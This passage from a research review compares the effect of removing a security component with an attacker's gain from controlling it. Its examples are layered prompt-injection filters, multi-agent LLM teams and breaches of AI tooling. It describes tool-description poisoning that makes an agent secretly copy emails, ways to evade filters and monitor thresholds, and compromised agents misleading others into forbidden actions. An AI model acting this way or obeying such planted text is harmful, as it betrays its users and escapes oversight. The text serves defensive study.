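Exploitability is low here only if the attacker has no other access. Someone who could change the gateway's configuration might switch the stage off and make it fail open, which would do almost five times as much damage. The count of 140 also comes from a fixed set of prompts. An attacker who controlled the verdict and knew the release rules could write new prompts to satisfy those rules, and nearly all of these prompts might get through. The tests included no such adaptive attacker.

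The evidence comes from one gateway, whose developers ran the study themselves. They reproduced its recorded evaluation exactly and released the records of their runs, which makes the counts credible. But their generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts, and the intact gateway detected only 31.2% of 900 attacks from outside collections. So an attacker might find it easier to use a different kind of prompt than to take over the arbitration stage.

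Changes elsewhere in the gateway also affected what an attacker could do with this verdict. In an earlier version, the gateway's memory of known attacks still contained entries from the test set. A benign verdict could then release 4,735 prompts, and pinning the verdict to "benign" let through 485 attacks that the gateway would otherwise have blocked. After the developers cleaned the memory, pinning the verdict let through about 140 such attacks.

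Removing a stage and controlling its verdict gave closer results in a filter that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated using public classifiers. The filter's costlier stage received 3,541 prompts, about half of them attacks, and a benign verdict could release 2,009 of them. The filter lost 1,533 detections when the stage was deleted and failed open, and 620 when its verdict was pinned to "benign". When the stage failed closed, the filter blocked 1,130 harmless prompts that it had previously allowed. An attacker who pinned the verdict to "malicious" would block exactly the same prompts, so removal correctly measures how much such an attacker could disrupt the service.

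The release rule explains much of the difference. In simulated filters, when a benign verdict could release a tenth of the stage's inputs, fail-open deletion changed more than nine times as many decisions as the two substitutions combined. When a benign verdict could release half of the inputs, deletion changed only 1.2 to 1.7 times as many. If a benign verdict can release every input and no later check intervenes, fixing the verdict at "benign" lets everything through, just as fail-open deletion does, so the two measures agree completely for an attacker who wants malicious prompts accepted.

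*SafeHarness* (2026) describes a filter that uses a language model only after an input matches a fixed pattern. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found in the filter's code that the match alone is enough to flag the input, so the model's verdict cannot change the flag. But the model also rewrites the text that the agent will read. An attacker who controlled the model might leave the malicious instructions in place or add new ones, and counting changed flags would not reveal the harm.

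### What developers measure

Most of the 19 layered defences in Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's survey were tested by removing or isolating parts to measure their contributions, but none was tested by replacing a part with a constant verdict. Seven sent only uncertain or suspicious inputs to a later stage, but none of the seven evaluations reported what share of those inputs were attacks. Five defences were tested with a different model in one stage. The 19 are a sample rather than a systematic review, so these proportions may not hold for layered defences in general.

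Of the evaluations in the sample, only *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fully explains what happened to a deleted stage's inputs. The ADR system monitors AI agents at Uber. A quick triage stage dismisses clearly harmless sessions and passes the rest to a slower stage, which can inspect source code and company policies. When Li and colleagues deleted triage, every session went to the slower stage. The share of attacks detected rose from 67% to 81%, but false alarms rose from none to two and the cost per task rose by 29%.

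By this measure, triage has a negative removal effect on attack detection. Controlling triage would do far more harm than removing it. A session that triage labels "harmless" never reaches the slower stage, so if an attacker forced it to label every session "harmless", ADR would presumably miss all 28 attacks it normally detects. Li and colleagues did not test this, but they list attempts to influence the triage model among the risks.

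Deleting ADR's triage stage has the same effect as a verdict of "suspicious" on every session, the least useful verdict for someone trying to avoid detection. By contrast, deleting BARBICAN's arbitration stage in fail-open mode does more damage than any verdict could. Other filters have a first stage like ADR's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a low-compute probe that monitors a model's exchanges and calls a more compute-intensive classifier only when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. An attacker who could keep the score below that threshold would avoid the second check.

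The removal effect also depends on how researchers count referrals for human review. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their earlier gateway, CASCADE, which can allow a request, block it or refer it for human review. Adding a language model as a reviewer changed no results when they counted both referrals and blocks as detections, but it turned 1,492 of 5,000 decisions from referrals into blocks (1,443 for attacks and 49 for harmless requests). Removing the reviewer therefore has a measurable effect only if researchers count referrals and blocks separately.

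### How overlapping checks hide a contribution

When several checks would stop the same attack, removing one of them may change little, as with the reviewers in the theory section. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap by testing every combination of three defence layers in chatbots that look up documents before answering. One layer screens the user's message, another limits the authority of retrieved documents, and the third checks the answer.

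Without any defence, 71.4% of attacks succeeded. With all three layers, 11.3% succeeded, a reduction of 60.1 percentage points. The table shows two ways to credit each layer with part of that reduction. It also gives each layer's Shapley value (its average added effect over every order of installing the layers), calculated here from the published results.

| Layer | Reduction when used alone | Increase when removed from the full defence | Shapley value |
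|---|---|---|---|
| Input screening | 27.2 points | 11.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Limits on documents | 19.6 points | 15.4 points | 16.5 points |
| Output checking | 32.8 points | 20.2 points | 25.5 points |
| Sum | 79.6 points | 46.7 points | 60.1 points |

Input screening alone stops more attacks than the limits on documents alone, but removing it weakens the full defence less, because the other layers also catch much of what it catches. Ahmed and colleagues state that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual contributions. This is true if a layer's contribution means the loss after removing it (46.7 points in total), but false if it means the reduction the layer achieves alone (79.6 points in total).

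If each layer can only block or approve, a prompt must pass every layer to succeed, so removing one layer from the full defence correctly measures how exploitable that layer is on the attacks tested. But an attacker who had learned to write prompts that the other two layers miss would face only the remaining layer, and controlling it would help them much more than the test shows. Ahmed and colleagues tested only attackers who did not know how the defence worked and did not adapt to it.

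In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) matched the attacks more closely to the protections they removed. They studied agents that operate websites and software tools, some of which write a plan before reading any untrusted text to resist prompt injection. The plan may contain branches, such as buying an item only if the displayed price is below $50. An attacker who can change what the agent sees, such as the price, may steer it into a harmful branch without adding any instructions.

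Zingrillo and colleagues' defence, COBRA, sets limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send. Their benchmark, STEER-Bench, has 101 tasks and 199 attack cases in nine groups, each targeting one protection. They ran each group's attacks first against the complete system, where none succeeded, and then with the targeted protection disabled.

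| Protection disabled | Attack cases | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on values in web requests | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on sites and operations | 24 | 100% |
| Checks on tool calls | 15 | 67% |
| Shared limits for web requests and tool calls | 72 | 100% |
| Rejection of values from untrusted sources | 33 | 55% |
| Detection of changed site or tool descriptions | 5 | 80% |
| Separation of planning from untrusted text | 9 | 67% |
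| Expiry of permissions after a branch | 10 | 100% |
| Limits across nested branches | 5 | 80% |

Of the 199 attacks, 174 succeeded when the protection they targeted was off. Every attack succeeded in four of the nine groups. In the other five, success ranged from 55% to 80% because another check still blocked some attacks. Zingrillo and colleagues point out that if switching off a protection left the success rate unchanged, this would not show that the protection is useless, because another defence or the model's own refusal might have stopped the attack.

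The percentages do not rank the protections by general importance, because each group uses different attacks and some groups have only five cases. They also measure the effect of removing a protection under attack, which can differ greatly from the effect in ordinary use. In 138 runs without an attack, COBRA's only recorded errors were four cases in which it blocked legitimate actions. A developer who looked only at these runs might conclude that switching off some protections would improve the system.

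Tests on OS-Harm, an existing benchmark, show a particularly clear overlap between two protections, the separation of planning from untrusted text and a proxy that checks outgoing requests. Both are relevant to 21 of the benchmark's attacks, in which the agent tries to send an unauthorised web request. The result with separate planning but no proxy comes from CaMeL-NOVA, an earlier agent. For the tests without separate planning, Zingrillo and colleagues told an agent to follow any instructions it saw on the screen.

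| | Proxy on | Proxy off |
|---|---|---|
| Separate planning | 0 of 21 attacks succeeded | 0 of 21 |
| No separate planning | 0 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

Removing either the proxy or separate planning has no effect on these 21 attacks, but removing both lets every attack through. An attacker who took over the proxy and made it approve every request would also gain nothing on these attacks, as long as planning stayed separate. By either measure, the proxy adds nothing in the complete system, but a developer who deleted it for that reason would leave separate planning as the only protection against these attacks.

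## Compromised agents compared with removed agents

A filter stage can return only a few verdicts, but an agent in a team of language models can send the other agents almost any message. An attacker who controls one agent can therefore cause harm that removing the agent would not. Researchers have ranked agents by how much each contributes and by how much an attacker gains from controlling it, but they have rarely done both for the same team.

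### How a team of agents works

In a multi-agent system, several language models with different instructions share a task. An orchestrator divides up the request. In larger teams, it hands the parts to coordinators, each managing a group of specialists. Each specialist has one job and a few tools for looking up records or taking actions. The specialists report back up to the orchestrator, which decides what to do.

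*MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank that works this way. When a customer asks to freeze a lost card, one group of specialists compares the customer's details with the bank's records and reviews recent activity. Another group checks the device, the account's history and the bank's policy. If neither group finds a problem, a third group, the only one with tools that can change an account, freezes the card.

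An agent without such tools can still be dangerous if agents that have them act on its reports. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, stresses that the harm depends on the authority an attacker can reach through an agent.

### Contribution and exposure

As with overlapping defence layers, removing agents one at a time undervalues those that duplicate each other. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of three agents that all produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them costs nothing, although the team would score zero without all three. The Shapley value, which the previous section used to credit defence layers, avoids this problem. For agent i it is

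φ(i) = Σ over groups S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of agents, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is the value assigned to the group. Each of the three identical agents gets a third of the 14 points.

In the formula, φ(i) is agent i's contribution if v(S) is the task score when only the agents in S are working, and its exposure if v(S) is the attack success rate when an attacker controls the agents in S.

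Suppose three agents pay a company's invoices. A reader extracts the amount and the supplier's account number, a checker compares them with the order, and a clerk sends the payment. If the clerk is missing, ordinary software sends the payment. The table gives invented values for every group.

| Group | Invoices paid correctly when only this group works | Frauds that succeed when an attacker controls this group |
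|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% |
| Reader | 60% | 0% |
| Checker | 0% | 0% |
| Clerk | 0% | 60% |
| Reader and checker | 90% | 60% |
| Reader and clerk | 60% | 60% |
| Checker and clerk | 0% | 90% |
| All three | 90% | 90% |

With three agents, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to joining nobody, 1/6 to joining each other agent alone and 1/3 to joining both. The clerk's exposure is therefore 60/3 + 60/6 + 90/6 + 30/3 = 55 points.

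| Agent | Loss when removed from the full team | Contribution | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 90 | 75 | 10 |
| Checker | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| Clerk | 0 | 0 | 55 |

The ranking by contribution is the exact reverse of the ranking by exposure. The company could delete the clerk and lose nothing, but an attacker would most like to control the clerk because it can change the account number after the check.

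Exposure differs slightly from exploitability. An attacker who controls only the reader gains nothing, but the reader has an exposure of 10 points because controlling it helps an attacker who also controls the checker. If the threat model allows the attacker only one agent, the single-agent rows of the first table are a better guide to exploitability.

An agent's measured contribution depends on what replaces the absent agents. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) discuss a team of a planner, a database agent and an analyst. They propose replaying a successful run until the absent agent's first turn. From then on, the absent agent does nothing or a fixed reference model takes its place, while the other agents continue. A negative contribution means the team does better without the agent. For failed runs, they propose penalising the first error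 and rewarding later attempts to repair it.

These scores are meant for training the agents, and the paper reports no experiments. Assigning blame for past errors would also not reveal the risk from an agent that works perfectly until an attacker takes it over.

### Removing and corrupting the same agents

Jiang and colleagues come closest to measuring both rankings on one system. They estimate each agent's contribution from a single run. A language model traces each scored point in the final answer back to the statements that support it and the agents that made them, and a program then calculates Shapley values from these links. On 50 medical questions answered by three agents, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.814 with those from exact Shapley values, while rankings from removing one agent at a time correlated at 0.575.

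Jiang and colleagues then studied four teams of five agents, with 50 cases for each team. They removed each agent in turn and reran the task. In separate tests, they inserted false information into each agent's work at three strengths. The table shows each agent's share of the total loss of quality under removal and under the strongest corruption.

| Team and test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
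| Meeting summaries: removal | 35.4% | 38.2% | 26.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Meeting summaries: corruption | 35.0% | 38.5% | 26.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Legal rules: removal | 26.9% | 14.5% | 29.8% | 28.8% | 0% |
| Legal rules: corruption | 25.3% | 18.2% | 30.0% | 26.5% | 0% |
| Calculations from tables: removal | 89.3% | 8.2% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Calculations from tables: corruption | 52.6% | 13.8% | 31.4% | 2.2% | 0% |
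| Medical safety: removal | 15.2% | 1.2% | 5.2% | 78.3% | 0% |
| Medical safety: corruption | 33.4% | 0.5% | 34.6% | 31.6% | 0% |

Removal and corruption gave almost identical results in the first two teams. In the meeting team, A, B and C each collected a different kind of information, so the others could not easily replace what was missing.

The results differed in the other two teams, mainly because of agent C. In the calculation team, C worked out the answer from figures and rules that A and B supplied. Removing C accounted for 0.6% of the total loss, but corrupting it accounted for 31.4%. In the medical team, C, which assessed the patient's risk, ranked third by removal, far behind D, but first by corruption. Jiang and colleagues note that later agents can sometimes repair a loss. In these teams, later agents may have managed without C's work but trusted it when it was wrong.

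Unlike the tests of EMAI on game-playing agents, which attacked only the highest-ranked agent, these tests corrupted every agent. But they measured lost quality, not an attacker's success at a chosen goal, and did not search for the most harmful false information. The percentages also do not show whether corruption did more damage overall than removal. Agent E, which only passed on D's answer, scored zero on both measures. This understates E's exploitability, because an attacker who fully controlled its output could replace the entire answer.

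Further tests by Jiang and colleagues support this concern about final agents. In one team, parallel branches did the work and a last agent merged and formatted the results. That agent contributed very little, but corrupting its instructions caused a large loss. In a chain of five agents, corrupting almost any of them, including the last two, whose contributions were low, did serious damage.

### Which agents carry the exposure

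Xu and colleagues measured exposure in the simulated bank, a software company and a customer relations department. They replaced the outputs of chosen agents with coordinated false reports that looked normal, then counted how often the team took a forbidden action, such as resetting a customer's password for an attacker. The attacker could not control the agent that took the action and had to mislead it through other agents. The test therefore leaves out the agents that take these actions, which may be the most exploitable.

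The bank had six agents that an attacker could control, so Xu and colleagues tested all 64 possible groups. In the two larger teams, they tested a sample of groups, most of them small.

A few agents had most of the exposure, and most had almost none. The agents that mattered varied by task. The agent that retrieves transactions was critical for attacks on payments but unimportant for other attacks. In a task that leaked personal data, the data engineer and the site reliability engineer, which keeps services running, had high exposure.

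Xu and colleagues also calculated an interaction term for each pair, which is how much the success from controlling both agents exceeds the sum of their separate effects. They averaged it over the other agents the attacker might control. In the invoice example, the reader and checker achieve nothing separately but 60% together, an interaction of 60 points. If the attacker already controls the clerk, the interaction between the reader and checker is zero, so the average is 30 points. The two engineers had a weak interaction despite their high individual exposure, so an attacker who picked the two most exposed agents might not get the best pair.

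When Xu and colleagues chose two agents based on exposure and interaction, their attacks achieved the forbidden action in 61.8% of attempts against teams built on Claude Opus 4.7, 55.6% against teams built on GPT-5.5, and 51.0% against teams built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They developed the attacks on the Claude teams and reused them on the others, so attacks designed for the other models might succeed more often.

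With Claude, 60% to 95% of attacks on the bank succeeded, depending on their type, compared with 25% to 35% of attacks on the customer relations team. Some attacks on the customer relations team may have failed because it could not do the work, as it completed none of its legitimate tasks involving deals and only 5% of those involving payments. The lower success rates therefore do not necessarily mean that this team was safer.

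Four earlier methods, which generally chose agents by their role descriptions, succeeded at most 1.0% of the time against Claude, 2.8% against GPT-5.5 and 19.4% against Gemini. These gaps are large, but the methods also differed in how they built their attacks and whether they revised failed attempts. Xu and colleagues did not test the choice of agents separately, for example by running the same attack on the most exposed pair, a random pair and the pair with the highest contribution. But their results for the software company show that success depended heavily on which pair they controlled.

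They did not measure removal effects either, but the bank example shows why those effects might differ from exposure. In one successful attack, the compromised specialists for identity and device checks vouched for someone trying to take over an account. The orchestrator approved the password reset even though another specialist had flagged suspicious activity. As with the three reviewers in the theory section, the effect of removing the identity specialist would depend on how the orchestrator handles a missing report. Refusing any request without that report would stop this attack but also block honest customers, while treating the missing check as passed would help the attacker.

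### How a team's structure changes the harm

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six teams, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in teams that pass work from one agent to the next, 10.5% in teams of equals that talk to each other, and 5.5% in hierarchical teams. Huang and colleagues attribute the small loss in hierarchical teams to a senior agent that sees several answers to the same problem.

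However, the faulty agent in the hierarchical teams was always a debater or a solver, never the judge or critic that produced the final result. A faulty judge might do much more damage, so the comparison partly depends on which agent the researchers made faulty.

The study also allows a rough comparison with removal. Normal teams performed about 5% better than a single agent working alone, while one faulty agent reduced performance by 11% to 18% on average, depending on the model and the type of fault. On these tasks, working alone reduced performance less than having one faulty teammate. But the faults were not chosen to maximize harm, and sometimes they helped. Inserted errors improved one debating team's performance by up to 12.1% when it judged the quality of texts.

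*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that a team's structure made little difference when one agent had malicious instructions. Averaged over ten models, attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time in teams with a central orchestrator and 47.4% of the time in two kinds of team without one. Structure mattered more when the attacker hid instructions in material the agents retrieved. These attacks succeeded 27.4% of the time with an orchestrator, compared with 56.4% when agents took turns in a fixed order.

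Kavathekar and colleagues warn that an orchestrator is also a single point of failure if an attacker compromises it. Removing the orchestrator would usually stop the team from working, so it should rank highly on both removal effect and exploitability.

Dividing work among agents can create a weakness even when no agent is compromised. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests from malicious users. A single GPT-4o agent controlling a web browser completed 10% of harmful tasks. When an orchestrator divided the browser tools between two specialists, the team completed 38%. The score on ordinary tasks also rose, from 92.9% to 95.2%, so a developer who looked only at that score would have preferred the more dangerous design.

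The rise in performance amounts to only one extra task out of 42 ordinary tasks. The increase in harm, from 10 to 38 out of 100 tasks, is much too large to be due to chance. Hagag and colleagues suggest that splitting a harmful request into small steps hides its purpose from the specialists.

No structure was safest in every case. The table compares a single agent with four specialists connected in three different ways. In a star, all messages go through an orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, and in a mesh, the agents communicate directly.

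| Structure | Browser: harmful tasks completed | Browser: ordinary tasks completed | Coding: harmful tasks completed | Coding: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |

The results also depended on the model. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks however the researchers divided the roles, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7%. These figures concern misuse by a user, so they do not show which structure best withstands a compromised agent.

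### Helpful parts that an attacker can use

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when developers add a component that normally improves an agent. The agents browse simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum websites. The attacker is another user of the site, such as a seller, who can alter only their own content. A basic agent has one model that looks at the page and chooses actions. Some agents also have an evaluator, which reviews each attempt and can have the agent retry with advice. Others have a value function, which scores possible actions so that the agent can search for the best one.

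Adding the evaluator reduced attack success by 23% relative to the basic agent when the attacker did not target the evaluator. When the attacker targeted both the evaluator and the model that chooses actions, attack success was higher than without an evaluator. The increase is given as 15% in the paper's abstract and 20% in its introduction. Attacking the value function increased attack success by 20%.

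If these percentages share a baseline, and attack success against the basic agent is set at 100, attack success is 77 with a working evaluator and 115 or 120 with a compromised one. Removing a working evaluator would therefore add 23 points, while compromising it would add 38 or 43. A removal test would show that the evaluator improves security, but not that a compromised evaluator is worse than none.

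Wu and colleagues also propose a way to trace how harm moves through an agent. They score each component's output by the highest attack success rate it could lead to if the attacker interfered with no later component. Suppose a captioning model describes images to the model that chooses actions. If 80% of the captions direct the agent towards the attacker's goal, the captions score 0.8. If the next model follows half of those captions, its actions score 0.4. Adding a component usually lowers the score if it reads only trusted information, but can raise it if it reads the attacker's content.

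## Security incidents that began in a minor component

In several breaches since 2025, attackers started with a component that its owner could have switched off with little disruption. They found these entry points themselves, whereas in experiments researchers decide which component the attacker may use. Reports on the breaches often describe what the component did and what access it had, which allows a rough comparison, outside the laboratory, between the effect of removing a component and how exploitable it is.

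### An experimental tool at LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that forwards requests from a company's applications to AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. On October 21, 2026, LiteLLM's own release system published a version containing malware that stole passwords and keys.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to an experimental internal tool called the LiteLLM Agent Platform. The tool ran AI agents that proposed code changes on GitHub, where the company develops its software. To do this, it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The developers used a token from the organisation owner's account, which gave the tool control of all the company's code, although they could have used one with limited permissions.

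In May, the company accidentally published a file containing the tool's master key. It soon removed the file but did not cancel the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and copy the owner's token. With that token, the attacker extracted more secrets, including two engineers' tokens, from the company's automated build jobs. The attacker then pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, used one stolen token to request a release, and used another to approve it.

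The malicious version stayed on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, for an hour and 43 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Downloads are only a rough measure of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) noted ten days after the attack that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed the malicious version.

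A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed this rule to release updates more often, so any two engineers could publish a version. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. Requiring two approvals helps only if an attacker must compromise two people separately, and here a single token let the attacker compromise both. The earlier results on Byzantine faults have the same limit, since they give the number of compromised components a system can survive but not how many an attacker can compromise with one stolen token.

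### A scanner, an office tool and a chatbot

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to Trivy, a program that scanned LiteLLM's software for known security flaws. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, criticises LiteLLM for giving Trivy access to every secret in its build system, including the token for publishing on PyPI. The security company Trend Micro explains that scanners need broad read access, so a compromised scanner already has legitimate access to many secrets.

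Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, had started replacing its own stolen credentials by March 1. According to Trend Micro, it did not replace them all at the same time, and the attackers may have seen some of the new ones. Both attacks on LiteLLM therefore seem to have depended on someone failing to cancel exposed credentials completely.

The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, estimates that the March attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. It describes a risk of unauthorised access, not confirmed thefts.

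In April 2026, the hosting company Vercel (2026) disclosed a breach that began with Context.ai, a small outside AI tool used by one of its employees. The attacker used access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's work Google account, and from there reached the employee's Vercel account and internal systems. The attacker then read some customers' environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and keys. The customers had not marked these variables as sensitive. Vercel found no tampering with the software packages it publishes.

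Vercel also warns customers that deleting their projects is not enough to protect them, because the stolen keys may still give attackers access to other systems. Removing a component after an attack therefore does not necessarily end the harm. An experiment that only switches the component off cannot show whether the harm would continue.

The same kind of access allowed a much larger theft in August 2025. Drift, Salesloft's chatbot for business websites, can connect to Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens for these connections. They used the tokens to copy Salesforce data, mostly between August 8 and 18. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports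 that up to 700 customers were affected.

Google found that the attackers did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce itself (Krebs on Security, 2025). The tokens alone were enough to request the records, so the attackers did not need to change the chatbot's answers. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) describes how they searched the data for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud services. Wiz reports that they also read a small number of Google mailboxes through Drift's email connection. Google then disabled its connection to Drift, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Customers could have measured the effect of removing Drift by comparing their sales before and after the shutdown.

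### Tools that an agent never calls

In 2025, security researchers showed that a tool's description can steer an AI agent even if the agent never calls the tool. The agent's model usually reads the descriptions of all available tools before choosing one, so someone who controls a single description can add instructions to the model's input.

Suppose an office agent can send email, read a calendar and convert currencies. The developer of the currency converter adds an instruction to its description to copy every email to an outside address. When a user asks the agent to email a contract, the agent also sends a copy to the attacker. The user never asked for a currency conversion, so changing the converter's output would have made no difference.

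The attack still works if an engineer disables the converter's code but leaves its description in place, and it stops if the engineer deletes both. With an honest description, deleting both would have almost no effect on office tasks that involve no foreign currency, so the converter's removal effect would be close to zero.

In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) measured how descriptions affect which agent a model chooses. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro 106 requests to book flights and a list of agents that included two versions of the same booking agent. When one version's description repeated the same text three times, the models chose it 89.6% of the time, although the repetition added no information. They also chose a positively described version over a negatively described one about 98% of the time, which is less surprising because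 a bad description is a reason to avoid an agent. When the two descriptions were similar in tone, the models still chose the more positive one 84% of the time.

These tests show that an attacker can influence a model's decision through a description before any tool or agent starts work. They do not measure how often an uncalled tool can change an agent's other actions, because the chosen agent received the task.

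### Privilege and reachability

The breaches at LiteLLM, Vercel and Salesloft's customers suggest that exploitability depended less on a component's function than on its privilege (what its permissions allow) and reachability (whether an attacker can get to it). Nobody measured the losses in the middle column, so they are estimates based on each component's function.

| Component | Probable loss without it | What its access allowed |
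|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's agent platform | Engineers would submit more code changes themselves | Control of all the company's code |
| Trivy in LiteLLM's build system | Developers would find known flaws later | Reading every secret in the build system |
| Context.ai at Vercel | One employee would lose a work tool | A route into that employee's Google account |
| Drift on business websites | Visitors would have no chatbot | Copying customer records from Salesforce |

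In the theory section's example of a controller, the second sensor normally stayed near zero, but an attacker could push it to 50. A token with excessive permissions creates the same kind of gap between normal use and what an attacker can do. The agent platform used its token to propose code changes, a tiny part of what the token allowed. A token limited to proposing changes would have made the tool much less exploitable but no less useful. Removing the tool would have had the same effect with either token.

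A breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, helps to separate the effect of access from other causes. Fireworks found unauthorised use of its internal credentials on October 6, 2026. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the losses at three of its customers:

- At Uber, the attacker read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks.
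- At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, a key issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents. Credentials in those records allowed the attacker to tamper with an extension that Cursor distributes.
- At Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, the exposed data included users' conversations with its AI assistant.

All three cases involved the same compromised supplier, but the losses varied with the data and keys each customer had given it. This supports the explanation based on privilege, although the attacker may also have put more effort into some customers than others.

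Other compromised components did little or no harm. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package, which developers use to call the company's models. LiteLLM calls the same models directly, without installing the package, so the malware could not reach it. That month, attackers also compromised TanStack, a widely used software library. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*, OpenAI found two affected devices and no evidence that the attackers had accessed customer data.

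Whether a component is reachable also depends on how the malware works. The malicious Mistral package ran only when a program loaded it. Neely, citing an analysis by the security company SafeDep, reports that the malware in LiteLLM's October release ran whenever any Python program started on the same machine. That release was therefore dangerous even if no program used LiteLLM.

### When attackers target the central component

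Attackers have also targeted the LiteLLM gateway directly. The gateway is a central component for a company that sends all its AI requests through it, because switching it off would cut every application off from its models. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* describes a flaw in the gateway's check of each caller's key. Under certain conditions, someone without a valid key could reach the gateway's database.

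That database can hold the keys to all of a company's accounts with AI providers. Clark (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-42208* that the first attack attempt came 36 hours after a public database listed the flaw, and that the attacker went directly to the tables containing keys. Clark's team saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys. Paganini (2026) reports in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws in May 2026. The listing does not show how much damage attackers did.

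A flaw in a much less important part of the gateway, a preview function for testing a connection to a tool server before saving it, was almost as serious (The Hacker News, 2026). Any logged-in user could exploit the function to run commands on the machine hosting the gateway, and CISA listed this flaw as exploited too. It scored 8.7 on a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, compared with 9.3 for the flaw in the key check. Removing the preview function would only inconvenience users, while removing the key check would either block every request or let anyone use the gateway.

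Privilege and reachability explain both flaws. The key check could query a database of secrets, and callers without a key could reach it. The preview function could run commands, but an attacker had to log in first. A central component often needs more access and must accept more requests than a minor one, so a high removal effect may sometimes indicate high exploitability.

Optional protections can carry the same risk. Shriki (2026) found in *Off Guard* that a logged-in LiteLLM user could take full control of its host through a feature that lets customers write their own safety checks. Many customers could switch this feature off without affecting ordinary requests.

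### What incident reports leave out

None of these reports measures the effect of removing the component. People usually judge a component to be minor after the breach, and a company may prefer to describe the entry point as a small outside tool. A better test would be to switch off each integration for a day before any attack and record what stopped working.

The result also depends on which step of an attack counts as the component. The October attack on LiteLLM began in an experimental tool, but the malware reached users through the release system, which the company needed to publish updates. The attack shows that removal effect and exploitability can differ greatly if the tool counts as the component, but that they agree if the release system does.

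Incident reports also cannot show whether minor components are breached more often than central ones, because nobody counts the minor components that attackers never breach. Suppose attackers breach 1% of a company's 1,000 minor components and 20% of its ten central ones. Ten of the twelve breaches would begin in a minor component, even though each central component was 20 times as likely to be breached. News coverage could exaggerate this pattern, since a breach through a chatbot or a security scanner is more surprising than one through a main server.

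CISA's catalogue also lists only flaws that attackers have exploited, so it cannot show how many similar components escaped attack. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports new entries for LiteLLM and other AI software in September.

Shriki reports that 9.6% of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways scanned on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no login. This is one of the few figures with a known total, but it measures how many copies of one central component were open to attack, not how many had been breached. A comparable figure for minor components would require companies to list all their integrations, including those that have never caused trouble, and the permissions each holds.
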